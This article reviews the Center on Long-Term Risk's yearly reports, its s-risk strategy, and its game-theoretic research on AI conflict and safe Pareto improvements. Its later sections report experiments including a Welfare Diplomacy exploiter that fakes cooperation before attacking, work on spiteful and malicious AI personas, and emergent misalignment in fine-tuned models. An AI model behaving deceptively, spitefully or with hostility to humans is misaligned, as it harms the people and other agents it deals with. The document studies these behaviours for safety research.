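# The Center on Long-Term Risk's annual reviews of its s-risk research and strategy

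## The organisation, its yearly reviews and what they can show

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London that works on s-risks, or "risks of astronomical suffering". In most years since the end of 2019, CLR or the foundation it grew out of has published a review of the past year with plans for the next. In a fundraising post from late 2022, CLR defined an s-risk more technically as the risk of an event that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are large relative to expected future suffering. Even a war that killed millions of people would probably fall far short of this threshold, because the comparison is with all the suffering that sentient beings may yet experience. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who once worked on s-risks at CLR's predecessor, notes that s-risks overlap only in part with existential risks (the risks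 of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential).

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies AI because it worries that a significant share of all future sentient beings could be locked into intense misery. It believes this would most likely involve transformative AI, meaning systems that change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Our plans for 2020* lists malevolence, accident and conflict as three routes to an s-risk. CLR ranked conflict among the most important and neglected of these, and singled out threats against altruistic values. If an altruist cares above all about preventing suffering, others could extract concessions by threatening to create it, and more powerful AI systems could carry out worse threats. The victims CLR has in mind are mostly artificial minds, which is why their numbers could become astronomical.

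Staff write on the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *About us* page that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. This is a form of suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. CLR does not think donors need to share this view. In the late-2022 post, it offered two other reasons to give: a donor may doubt that the future is good enough to make preventing extinction the first priority, or may think that too few people work on s-risks.

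CLR began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland. It dates its founding to July 2013, and according to its *Transparency* (2026) page, volunteers did all the work that year and expenses in 2014 came to $28,422. It was then called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Brian Tomasik did much of the early thinking, and in 2016 the group coined the term "s-risk". FRI belonged to what became the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss non-profit in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. EAF also ran projects on global health, farm animals and wild animals. In 2019 EAF narrowed its focus to s-risks and moved its headquarters from Berlin to London. In 2020 it merged its s-risk work with FRI under the present name. The group chose a new name because staff had come to find "Foundational Research Institute" too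 grandiose and people kept confusing EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. CLR became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

The yearly posts start just before the change of name, run fairly regularly until the end of 2023, and then stop for a year. Clifton (2025), in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, announced that he was stepping down as executive director because he had come to doubt that anyone can tell whether work on s-risks does good or harm. His successors then published a short statement of plans, Taylor and Cook's *2025 Plans* (2025), and a mid-year newsletter, Taylor's *Summer Update 2025* (2025). The yearly reviews resumed with the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), which Tristan Cook wrote. The latest post is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

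| Date | Author | Type of post |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | EAF, later Center on Long-Term Risk | Plans for 2020, review of 2019 |
| Late 2020 | CLR | Review of 2020, plans for 2021 |
| Early 2022 | CLR senior staff | Annual report for 2021, plans for 2022 |
| Late 2022 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Fundraiser for 2023, review of 2022 |
| Late 2023 | Jesse Clifton | Review of 2023, plans and fundraiser |
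| January 2025 | Clifton, with Cook and Taylor | Change of leadership |
| February 2025 | Taylor and Cook | Plans for 2025, no review |
| July 2025 | Taylor | Summer update |
| 4 December 2025 | Tristan Cook | Review of 2025, plans and fundraiser |
| Summer 2026 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Summer update |

The series has no year-end review of 2024. The nearest substitute is the trustees' report in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), which charity law requires and which a trustee signed only on 29 October 2025. No review of 2026 has appeared so far, and the newest entry on the Center's *Updates* page is the summer update. The 2025 review came out in the first week of December, so the next may simply be due.

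### How staff judge their own work

In the first post CLR adopted four "deliberately vague performance questions", modelled on the self-evaluations of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities:

- Has CLR made progress towards becoming a group with an outsized effect on research and on the people who shape the future?
- Has its work led to research progress that helps reduce s-risks, in-house or elsewhere?
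- Has it communicated its research to its target audience, and has that audience engaged with it?
- Is it a healthy organisation, with an effective board, sound policies and adequate reserves?

Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) answer the review questions themselves. For *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, someone put the questions to the team and wrote an overall assessment from the replies. Senior staff wrote the assessments for 2021. A year later, CLR asked whether each research group had made relevant progress, whether its work had reached its audience, and what feedback it had received.

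It makes some sense for CLR to ask vague questions in its reviews, because nobody can observe a reduction in the probability of an astronomical catastrophe, and counting papers would reward publishing whether or not it reduced the risk. But CLR answers these questions with adjectives. In its 2022 review, it rated progress as "significant" for the group that studies conflict between AI systems, "moderate" for the researchers on decision theory and broad strategy, and "modest" for community building, the same rating community building had received the year before. CLR did not say what would have led to a lower rating.

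The figures in the reviews mostly measure whether participants liked an event. Guests at a 2019 workshop near San Francisco rated its content 4.3 out of 5 and thought attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Participants in a 2022 retreat thought it was 8.1 times as valuable. These are decent scores for a workshop, but they provide very little information about s-risks. CLR also acknowledged that it had not systematically assessed how much difference its summer fellowship made to fellows' careers, although several had gone on to other research organisations.

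At the end of 2020 CLR planned to ask outside experts to assess its research and was considering surveys, interviews and close readings of particular papers. A year later it conceded that it still had no systematic evaluation of its research, especially by external peers. It blamed a lack of capacity and added that its unusual priorities made such evaluation hard anyway. Since its 2022 review, CLR has said that it evaluates its work by submitting articles to journals and conferences and asking outside researchers to comment on drafts. The trustees described the same method in almost the same words in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) and again for 2024. Journal referees can find errors in a proof, but they do not usually judge whether the topic was the right one for a charity with a dozen staff.

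The late-2022 post includes some outside opinion, in testimonials that CLR picked for a fundraiser. The most useful comes from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California. He said he was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and that he had occasionally seen small amounts of progress. He also said he would endorse CLR more strongly if it spent less effort on what looked to him like obvious dead ends.

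In the same post, staff also acknowledged that their main public series on AI conflict that year "didn't get much engagement". Because the post was asking for money, this admission deserves more trust than the favourable descriptions around it.

The later reviews contain much less self-assessment. The December 2019 post had a section on mistakes, including a shortfall in written research and two failed attempts at hiring. The reviews of 2020, 2021 and 2022 assessed the organisation function by function, including the board's performance and the state of internal policies. Jesse Clifton called his review of 2023 a "brief overview", and Cook used the same phrase in 2025. Both reviews list research themes, publications, programmes, staff changes and a fundraising target. Clifton still admitted that community building had been slow and that the group had a lot of "research debt", and Cook wrote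 that departures had reduced community work. But neither review answers the four questions. The reviews from 2023 on show what CLR worked on, but rarely which research staff thought had gone badly, who had read it, or what outside researchers thought of it.

The statutory reports replace only part of the missing information. They contain audited accounts, the trustees' names and the reserves policy. For a fuller account of 2023, the trustees referred readers to the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, which was the short overview. For 2024 they listed four areas of research progress, in exactly the same words as for 2023. The auditors' opinion covers the accounts but not the description of achievements.

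### Research that stays private

CLR also deliberately leaves much of its research unpublished, which limits what the reviews can show. In footnotes to the 2021 and 2022 reviews, it explained that raising the salience of s-risks could be harmful, and that withholding so much research makes "a coherent and informative public review" of its progress difficult.

The footnotes do not explain the harm, but *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), a document for people who write about suffering in the far future, describes one worry more fully. Someone might decide that human extinction would be good and try to help cause it if they held three beliefs together: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should always maximise expected value by one's own lights even against common sense and the views of most other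 people, and that one should take one's explicit ideas literally and act on them. Vollmer and his co-authors already discouraged the second belief and regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so they asked writers to do less to spread the first. They also suggested sharing risky texts among researchers as private files, and said that EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way.

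The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not publish all of its research. In 2019 it circulated nine internal papers at its workshops. In 2022 it had not shared "a significant majority" of the year's research with its target audiences. Clifton wrote that most of the 2023 work on how early commitments could lead AI systems into conflict was non-public, and CLR said much the same in 2025 about its research on when interventions against s-risks are robust.

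Caution only partly explains why work goes unpublished. In 2019 CLR was satisfied with its internal drafts but unhappy with how few it had finished. In 2022 two researchers had "a large number of unpublished ideas to be written up", and Clifton's research debt a year later was the same problem. An unpublished paper may therefore be dangerous, unfinished or just not very good, and an outsider can't tell which. Clifton reports significant progress in 2023 on understanding commitments and conflict, but a reader can check only two forum posts and a draft paper and has to take the rest on trust. At the same time, a short list of publications doesn't prove that little happened.

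### The communication guidelines of 2019

The document by Vollmer and colleagues was one of two sets of guidelines. Until 2018, people working on s-risks collaborated little with the larger group of longtermists (people who prioritise improving the far future) working on existential risks. EAF wanted to bring the two groups closer, so it worked with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Each side wrote guidelines for its own people.

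EAF asked suffering-focused writers to do four things. The first was to minimise the chance that a reader comes away contemplating human extinction as a goal, preferably by writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future may be overall. The second was to present their views in a balanced way, going beyond academic norms to include some of the best opposing arguments. The third was to promote cooperation and compromise, and the fourth was to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Where cooperation and honesty conflicted, EAF wanted writers to "side with honesty".

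In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked longtermists to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity avoids extinction. He also asked them to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as the high value of creating many flourishing generations, and to mention ways of preventing astronomical harms when the audience was receptive. But he said nobody should overstate how plausible they found an idea or cite work that did not deserve it. Endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

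Neither document was meant for the public at first. EAF asked readers to check with Stefan Torges, its co-director, before sharing its guidelines. In November 2019 Knutsson (2019) published an account of questioning Torges about them. In a separate essay, he discussed the guidelines together with a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, under a heading about "censoring research and suppressing ideas". EAF itself linked the two in its plans for 2020, where it said it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks and gave that grant as an example. This does not show that the money was payment for restraint, but it makes the question fair. EAF published the guidelines in December 2019 and admitted that it should have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

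A commenter on the December 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post objected that the trade was lopsided. Longtermists give up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, the commenter argued, because it is terrible on almost any moral view, whereas suffering-focused writers were to cite arguments against their own ethics. The deal might therefore be a net loss for anyone who thought it important to promote those ethics. Jonas Vollmer replied that both texts give much the same advice, which is to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main concerns while representing one's own views honestly. He added that balanced arguments persuade more people and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter granted that the arrangement might be fair but still saw a difference in how each side dealt with the other's concerns.

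The texts support the commenter on that point. Beckstead asked longtermists to flag their moral assumptions, which is more than the commenter acknowledged. But he did not ask them to present the best arguments against those assumptions or suggest that they reconsider publishing anything central to their position. EAF asked its own side to do both. One can defend these unequal terms on the grounds that the feared violence would come from people who think the future is bad, but Vollmer did not make that argument in his reply.

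CLR had promised to reassess the costs and benefits at the end of 2020, but in that year's review it postponed the evaluation "by a few months". In the report for 2021 it said that, after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it had extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough effort that year. The reviews of 2022, 2023 and 2025 do not report a result.

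## Theoretical research on conflict between AI systems, and the doubts about acting on it

Research on conflict at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of an agenda that Jesse Clifton wrote in 2019, when he was a part-time researcher and a PhD student in statistics. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) draws on game theory, international relations, machine learning and several other fields to look for ways of preventing conflict between transformative AI systems. Its preface, which CLR quoted when it singled out threats in its plans for 2020, warns that threats "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering" and cites the Cold War as a case of threats endangering civilisation. An accident may happen to cause suffering, but someone making a threat picks an outcome because the target finds it terrible, and this difference matters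 for s-risks.

If everyone bargains well, nobody has to carry out a threat. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. A bargaining failure occurs when the parties end up in destructive conflict anyway. States sometimes fail to reach a deal because they can't trust each other to keep it once the balance of power shifts. AI systems might do better, for example by letting others read their code or by handing a decision to a successor that cannot change its instructions. Clifton's agenda therefore has a section on credible commitments. But an AI that can bind itself to a peace treaty can use the same ability to commit to carrying out a threat.

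### Commitment races

In a 2019 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a grantee of CLR's fund, described the danger of commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself first, so the parties may bind themselves too early. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If one AI does this and the other finds out in time, the other can fight or take the remaining 40%, and it will take the 40% if fighting would be worse. Both AIs therefore have a reason to commit early, perhaps before they have thought much about bargaining. But checking what the other has done takes time, and if both commit before checking, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down.

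An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni replies that the other AI could exploit this promise by making a high demand, so the first AI may decide not to make it.

In his review of 2023, Clifton wrote that many researchers saw commitment races as a potentially important cause of AI conflict, but that "a precise understanding of the mechanisms" had been missing. He did not elaborate, but one gap is that the account above does not explain why two very capable agents would enter a commitment race when both can see how it may end.

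CLR has published one possible answer. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, trace the failure to what the parties believe about each other. In their example, two people leave it to AI assistants to choose a time for a meeting:

| Time both assistants choose | Payoff to person 1 | Payoff to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
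| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each person expects the other's program to pick its owner's favourite slot unless it faces a program that always picks the other slot, in which case it picks that slot too. Each person's best reply is then a program that always picks their own favourite. Both people submit such a program, so the assistants choose slots 1 and 2, and nobody meets. Each person reasoned correctly but was too optimistic about the other's program. Access to the code didn't help, because both had submitted programs whose choice doesn't depend on it.

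### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Two parties heading for war have many such improvements available, but they may disagree about which one is fair, or about who would win. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how they bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the bargaining goes. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as war would, without the destruction.

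Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the idea its formal definition in 2022. They consider people who send delegates to play a game Γ with payoffs u. Let Π stand for the way the delegates play, so that Π(Γ) is the outcome they reach in Γ. The people do not know Π and do not even have probabilities for it. They can, however, instruct the delegates to play a different game Γˢ. This new game is an SPI on Γ if, for every player i and every Π that the assumptions allow,

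uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)).

Both sides of the inequality use the people's real payoffs, even when the delegates have been told to pursue different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about Π: delegates never choose an action when another would serve them better whatever the opponent does, and they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

A worked example comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In the game of Chicken two players each dare or swerve, and if both dare they crash. In this version player 2 can also concede, which would give player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so we can assume that nobody concedes. Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement. They will write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal the slips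 together, and then do what the agreement prescribes for that pair of slips:

| Slips (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
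| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Halving a player's payoffs and adding a constant does not change which choices are better for that player, so the players should write on the slips whatever they would have done in ordinary Chicken. In every row, at least one player does better and neither does worse. The players can sign even if each expects the other to swerve, although they could never agree on a single outcome in that case. They still crash sometimes, because an SPI makes conflict less harmful but does not necessarily prevent it.

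### Surrogate goals

CLR's best-known SPI is the surrogate goal, a harmless goal given to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent's principal cares about. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

All the numbers in this example are invented. One AI, A, works for people who want to prevent suffering. Another, B, demands resources worth 10 units and threatens to cause 100 units of suffering if A refuses. A gives in 70% of the time. When A refuses, B carries out the threat half the time and loses resources worth 5 units by doing so. B therefore carries out the threat in 15% of cases, and the expected harm is 15 units of suffering. On average, B gains 7 units from concessions and loses 0.75 from carrying out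 threats, for a net gain of 6.25.

Now A's designers also make it dislike having a certain meaningless pattern written on computer disks. A gives in to threats to write the pattern as often as it gave in to threats of suffering, but B loses only 4 by writing it. B expects to gain 6.4 from this threat, so it prefers it to threatening suffering. B still carries out the threat in 15% of cases, but the expected suffering falls from 15 units to zero. A's principals lose as much in concessions as before.

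The example works only if A responds the same way to both kinds of threat. If A gave in to threats about the pattern only half the time, B would expect a payoff of 4 and go back to threatening suffering. If A gave in 90% of the time, B would expect 8.8, and threats would be more attractive than before.

B must also believe that A will respond this way. DiGiovanni suggests that a target could compensate a doubtful threatener by making surrogate threats noticeably easier to carry out. In 2023, Oesterheld, Nathaniel Sauerberg and CLR staff considered whether monitoring an AI developer's computing hardware could make a surrogate goal credible. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs whose commitments others can verify only after the fact, and shows that in some settings even deciding whether an SPI exists is computationally hard.

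### Would the parties agree to one?

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if all the parties use it, but some of them may still not want to. A party may fear that others will bargain harder against anyone who would lose less from conflict. The parties may also insist on different SPIs, which creates a new bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues address these worries with programs that renegotiate. Each program computes the outcome if both sides followed their original strategies. If that outcome is conflict and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow the original strategies. In the scheduling example, they could move every clash to slot 3, where each person gets 1. Each would also get 1 by giving in completely, so neither side gains by bargaining harder in the hope of ending up in slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under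 certain assumptions, each player weakly prefers programs that guarantee it at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient deal. They also prove that, in general, players cannot count on more.

The assumptions are fairly strong. Players choose their programs independently of each other, can read each other's code exactly, and are certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni says that the main argument does not seem to need independent choices, though he has yet to check this and the work is unpublished. He also reports a flaw that Lukas Finnveden pointed out. One of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively against it. DiGiovanni thinks the fix is straightforward but has not confirmed this formally.

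SPIs can also create moral hazard, because an agent that expects an SPI to soften any conflict may raise its original demand. DiGiovanni asks which of two tests an agent's demands must pass. The weaker test requires the demands to be the same whether or not the counterpart takes part in the SPI. The stricter test also requires them to be the same as if the agent had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60% from every counterpart passes the weaker test, but it fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the counterpart would refuse. CLR does not yet know which test a counterpart would apply. If it is the stricter one, an AI may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

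Promoting SPIs could undermine them, for example if developers and their AIs come to rely on SPIs and take a harder line in the meantime, which would give others less reason to join in. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its 2025 review that it had refined its understanding of when such interventions would backfire, but it gave no details.

CLR also has to explain why it should work on SPIs, since DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs will probably use them by default. He answers that someone may make this impossible first. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval, which sounds like a sensible safety measure. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The case for CLR's work therefore depends on AIs that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but have lost, or never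 noticed, a remedy that would benefit them. This seems possible, but it is a much narrower case than the general importance of AI conflict would suggest, and nobody has estimated how likely it is.

### From an overseer's manual to a research agenda

CLR first hoped to pass on its advice in an "overseer's manual" that would help people who supervise advanced AI systems stop those systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies. It worked on the content in 2022 and planned to continue in 2023. At the end of 2023, Clifton thought CLR could write down basic recommendations, which were to implement SPIs and leave difficult bargaining questions to wiser successors. He planned a draft within a few months.

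Two years later CLR reported that it had written summaries for collaborators of its earlier internal work on the manual, including a post on how AIs might need to be "wiser". By then it described the manual's purpose as preventing mistakes in acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate reach a kind of deal by reasoning about each other. CLR does not announce a finished manual for overseers in any of the reviews.

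Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL) is the related idea that, in a large enough universe, some distant agents probably reason much as we do, so acting partly on their values is evidence that they will act partly on ours. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, two of the three lead researchers put ECL at the top of their plans. Emery Cooper wanted to know whether it should change altruists' priorities, and Kokotajlo wanted to know how likely future agents are to practise it anyway. If the argument is right, it becomes more important that AI systems cooperate well with agents who have other values. Neither of CLR's current research streams is about ECL.

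In 2025 CLR turned from the manual to drafting policies that AI companies could adopt, and in its December review it promised to develop these into "concrete, practical asks". It discussed its proposals with outside researchers at a workshop in February 2026. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summer update, the guests stressed the need for more conceptual work and for tests that look for unambiguously bad behaviour in models. The agenda that followed in April has three streams:

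- Evaluations and datasets, to find cases where current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs.
- Conceptual research on when agents would agree to SPIs and how the option might be lost, together with a "pitch" to AI companies.
- Preparation for handing SPI research to AI assistants, including a benchmark of which tasks they can do reliably.

The pitch is for companies to keep the option of SPIs open where this takes few resources, and explicitly not to make expensive or far-reaching changes to training. This is a smaller request than the December plan suggested, which is probably wise while CLR is still unsure when SPIs work. By the summer CLR had posted a first report on the evaluations and was building the benchmark, but it said very limited capacity was holding the agenda back. The basic reasoning is unchanged in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026): transformative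 AIs will probably be better placed than people to implement SPIs, so the task for now is to keep anyone from ruling SPIs out.

### The argument from cluelessness

Doubts about acting on this research go back at least to the report for 2021. In that report, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that its best candidate interventions were still either "indirect", such as doing more research or building capacity, or "non-robust", and so needed further study before it implemented them. After long discussions of how efforts to shape the far future might backfire, some staff had begun reading about decision-making under deep uncertainty.

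Clifton stepped down in January 2025 because of a more far-reaching doubt. He thought we are clueless about the sign of interventions against s-risks, meaning that we cannot say whether they reduce or increase total suffering in expectation. He thought the same might be true of attempts to improve total welfare. The three other members of the conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

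Clifton's announcement only summarised his reasons. A fuller treatment is *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper by Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, whose abstract appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. Applied to s-risks, the argument runs roughly like this:

- An altruist should judge an action by all its expected consequences, including those in the distant future.
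- Work against s-risks could have many such consequences, and some of them would increase suffering.
- The evidence does not support precise probabilities for these consequences. At best it supports ranges, and any single number within a range would be arbitrary.
- If an action looks good on some probabilities within the ranges and bad on others, the altruist cannot say that it is better or worse than doing nothing.

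Suppose, again with invented numbers, that promoting SPIs has between a 1 and a 4 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and between a 1 and a 3 in a million chance of causing an equally bad one. The net effect could be anything from lowering the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a million to raising it by 2 in a million. Someone willing to use the midpoints will find a small benefit and go ahead, but someone who thinks the midpoints are arbitrary cannot say whether promoting SPIs helps on balance. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a person must always have a best guess, and further research on AI will not settle it unless it greatly narrows the ranges.

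Kollin and his co-authors propose that altruists should "bracket" the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. They argue that this favours helping people and animals in the near term. They acknowledge that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first, but argue that a natural extension of it keeps people from making a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Clifton moved much of his work to animal welfare grants, although he was unsure whether cluelessness undermined those too.

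His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict, that CLR was probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the low probability of the outcomes it wants to prevent makes robust action harder. They remained convinced that CLR's mission should continue, but did not say which step of the argument they rejected.

Taylor and Cook's plans for 2025 begin to offer a better reply. They wanted CLR to build expertise and contacts in AI safety while it studied "strategic readiness", its name for research on when, and under what conditions, an intervention would reliably reduce s-risk. They proposed to sketch scenarios of near-term AI progress, model the effects of interventions, and identify the conditions in which to act. This makes sense if CLR can expect to know more later and if building capacity is fairly harmless in the meantime.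 A convinced sceptic would doubt both, because a larger and better-connected group can also do more damage.

By the end of 2025 CLR had written a memo on what makes an intervention "robust" and developed tools for judging whether its projects might make things worse. For 2026 it planned to analyse how those projects could backfire and to watch for signs that it was time to intervene. The summer 2026 update lists only two research streams, model personas and SPIs. Strategic readiness, which had its own heading in the previous review, is not listed as a stream, although one summer fellow was working on s-risk macrostrategy, the study of which broad approaches to prioritise.

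Clifton had listed DiGiovanni among those with a similar view on cluelessness. DiGiovanni now leads the SPI stream, and in the April agenda he recommends SPIs as "unusually robust" but does not discuss cluelessness. By robust he means that certain SPIs, all else equal, neither make conflict more likely through higher demands nor make a party easier to exploit through lower ones. He also warns that attempts to keep SPIs available could have large negative side effects, which is why CLR is concentrating on narrow failures of reasoning in AI models rather than on how they bargain in general. The argument from cluelessness is mostly about what "all else equal" leaves out, though these narrow failures may well be the safest place to start.

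## Experiments with AI systems

CLR runs experiments alongside its theoretical work. The early ones studied how AI systems play games with each other, first simple learning programs and later language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2025, most have been about the character of language models.

### Fairness and Diplomacy

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) asked whether programs that are good at cooperating can still fail to cooperate when they have different standards of fairness. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. A player who wants the highest total will favour B, but a player who wants the best result for whoever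 is worse off will favour S. A player who wants to maximise the product of the two payoffs will favour a shared coin toss between the two outcomes, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Each standard is impartial, so the players can fail to agree even if neither is selfish.

The researchers trained programs separately and then paired them up, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs usually cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse with new partners that had the same standard of fairness, and much worse with new partners that had a different one. In a more complicated game, some programs punished a partner's attempt at a fairer split as if it were cheating.

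Programs that could switch between several standards did better, and failed only when the two players had no standard in common. But a flexible program ends up following the standard of any partner that won't switch, so it is easier to exploit. Lyzhov, Maxime Riché and Jesse Clifton worked on the paper at CLR, and Stastny did part of the research as an intern there. The setting was very simple, with two players who each knew exactly what the other wanted.

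Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, tested language models in a much richer game. In ordinary Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and move armies around a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 "supply centres" wins. Any alliance therefore comes at someone's expense. The researchers changed three rules:

- Each year, players receive points equal to the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of military units they have.
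- The game ends after a fixed number of years.
- Nobody wins. Each player just tries to collect as many points as possible.

All players can do well in this version by disarming, as long as nobody takes advantage. When the same model played all seven countries, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than a random player, but many of the other models did not. The researchers then added an exploiter, which cooperated until the others had few units left, switched to a program trained for conquest, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. A single exploiter gained at the others' expense. The language models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it started attacking.

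Clifton co-supervised the study and Hannah Erlebach worked on it as a CLR summer fellow, but the lead author, Gabriel Mukobi, was at Stanford. The researchers could run only five games per condition, and the models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The trade-off from 2021 appeared here too, since the models that cooperated best did not defend themselves.

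### From malevolent people to malicious personas

CLR's interest in the character of AI systems also comes from work on malevolent people. In a 2020 essay, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that leaders with traits such as sadism and psychopathy could do great harm to the long-term future. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) took up a similar worry about AI. It defined spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions", where "terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake.

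Spite makes conflict worse. Ordinarily, an agent that carries out a threat harms its own interests and gains nothing directly from the victim's suffering. A spiteful agent counts the victim's loss as a gain, so it loses less by carrying out threats and has less reason to compromise. In people, spite tends to occur together with other dark traits. If this is true of AI systems, a spiteful system may also be sadistic or manipulative.

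In his 2023 review, Clifton gave a practical reason for this work: developers who do not fully succeed in giving an AI the right goals may still be able to roughly shape its dispositions and so avoid outcomes worse than extinction. CLR first planned to measure such dispositions in language models. In early 2025, Taylor and Cook considered three directions for the empirical work: personas, long interactions between several AI systems, and AI assistants for strategy research. CLR chose personas, which are broad, stable patterns of character that a model shows across tasks.

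In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says it is mainly worried about the deliberate creation of suffering. CLR calls traits that make this more likely "s-risk conducive properties". Its earlier agenda concentrated on measuring these traits and on suffering that results from conflict. The new one focuses more on how the traits emerge and how to steer them, and also covers AI systems that might want to create suffering for reasons other than conflict.

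CLR thinks a malicious persona matters more for s-risks than most other alignment failures because a malicious AI might aim to cause suffering for its own sake, and would then have a reason to cause more of it as its power grew. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone for their resources, but it has no particular reason to make anyone suffer. This argument concerns how bad the outcome would be, not how likely such an AI is.

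In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) added that personas are a good way to think about how training will affect a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. They also expected that preventing malicious personas would reduce the risk of extinction as well as s-risks, which gives other AI safety researchers a reason to work on the topic even if they do not share CLR's priorities.

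### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The models also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by expressing hostility to humanity, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict it. Taylor described Warncke, who later took charge of CLR's empirical research, as a lead author of the original paper.

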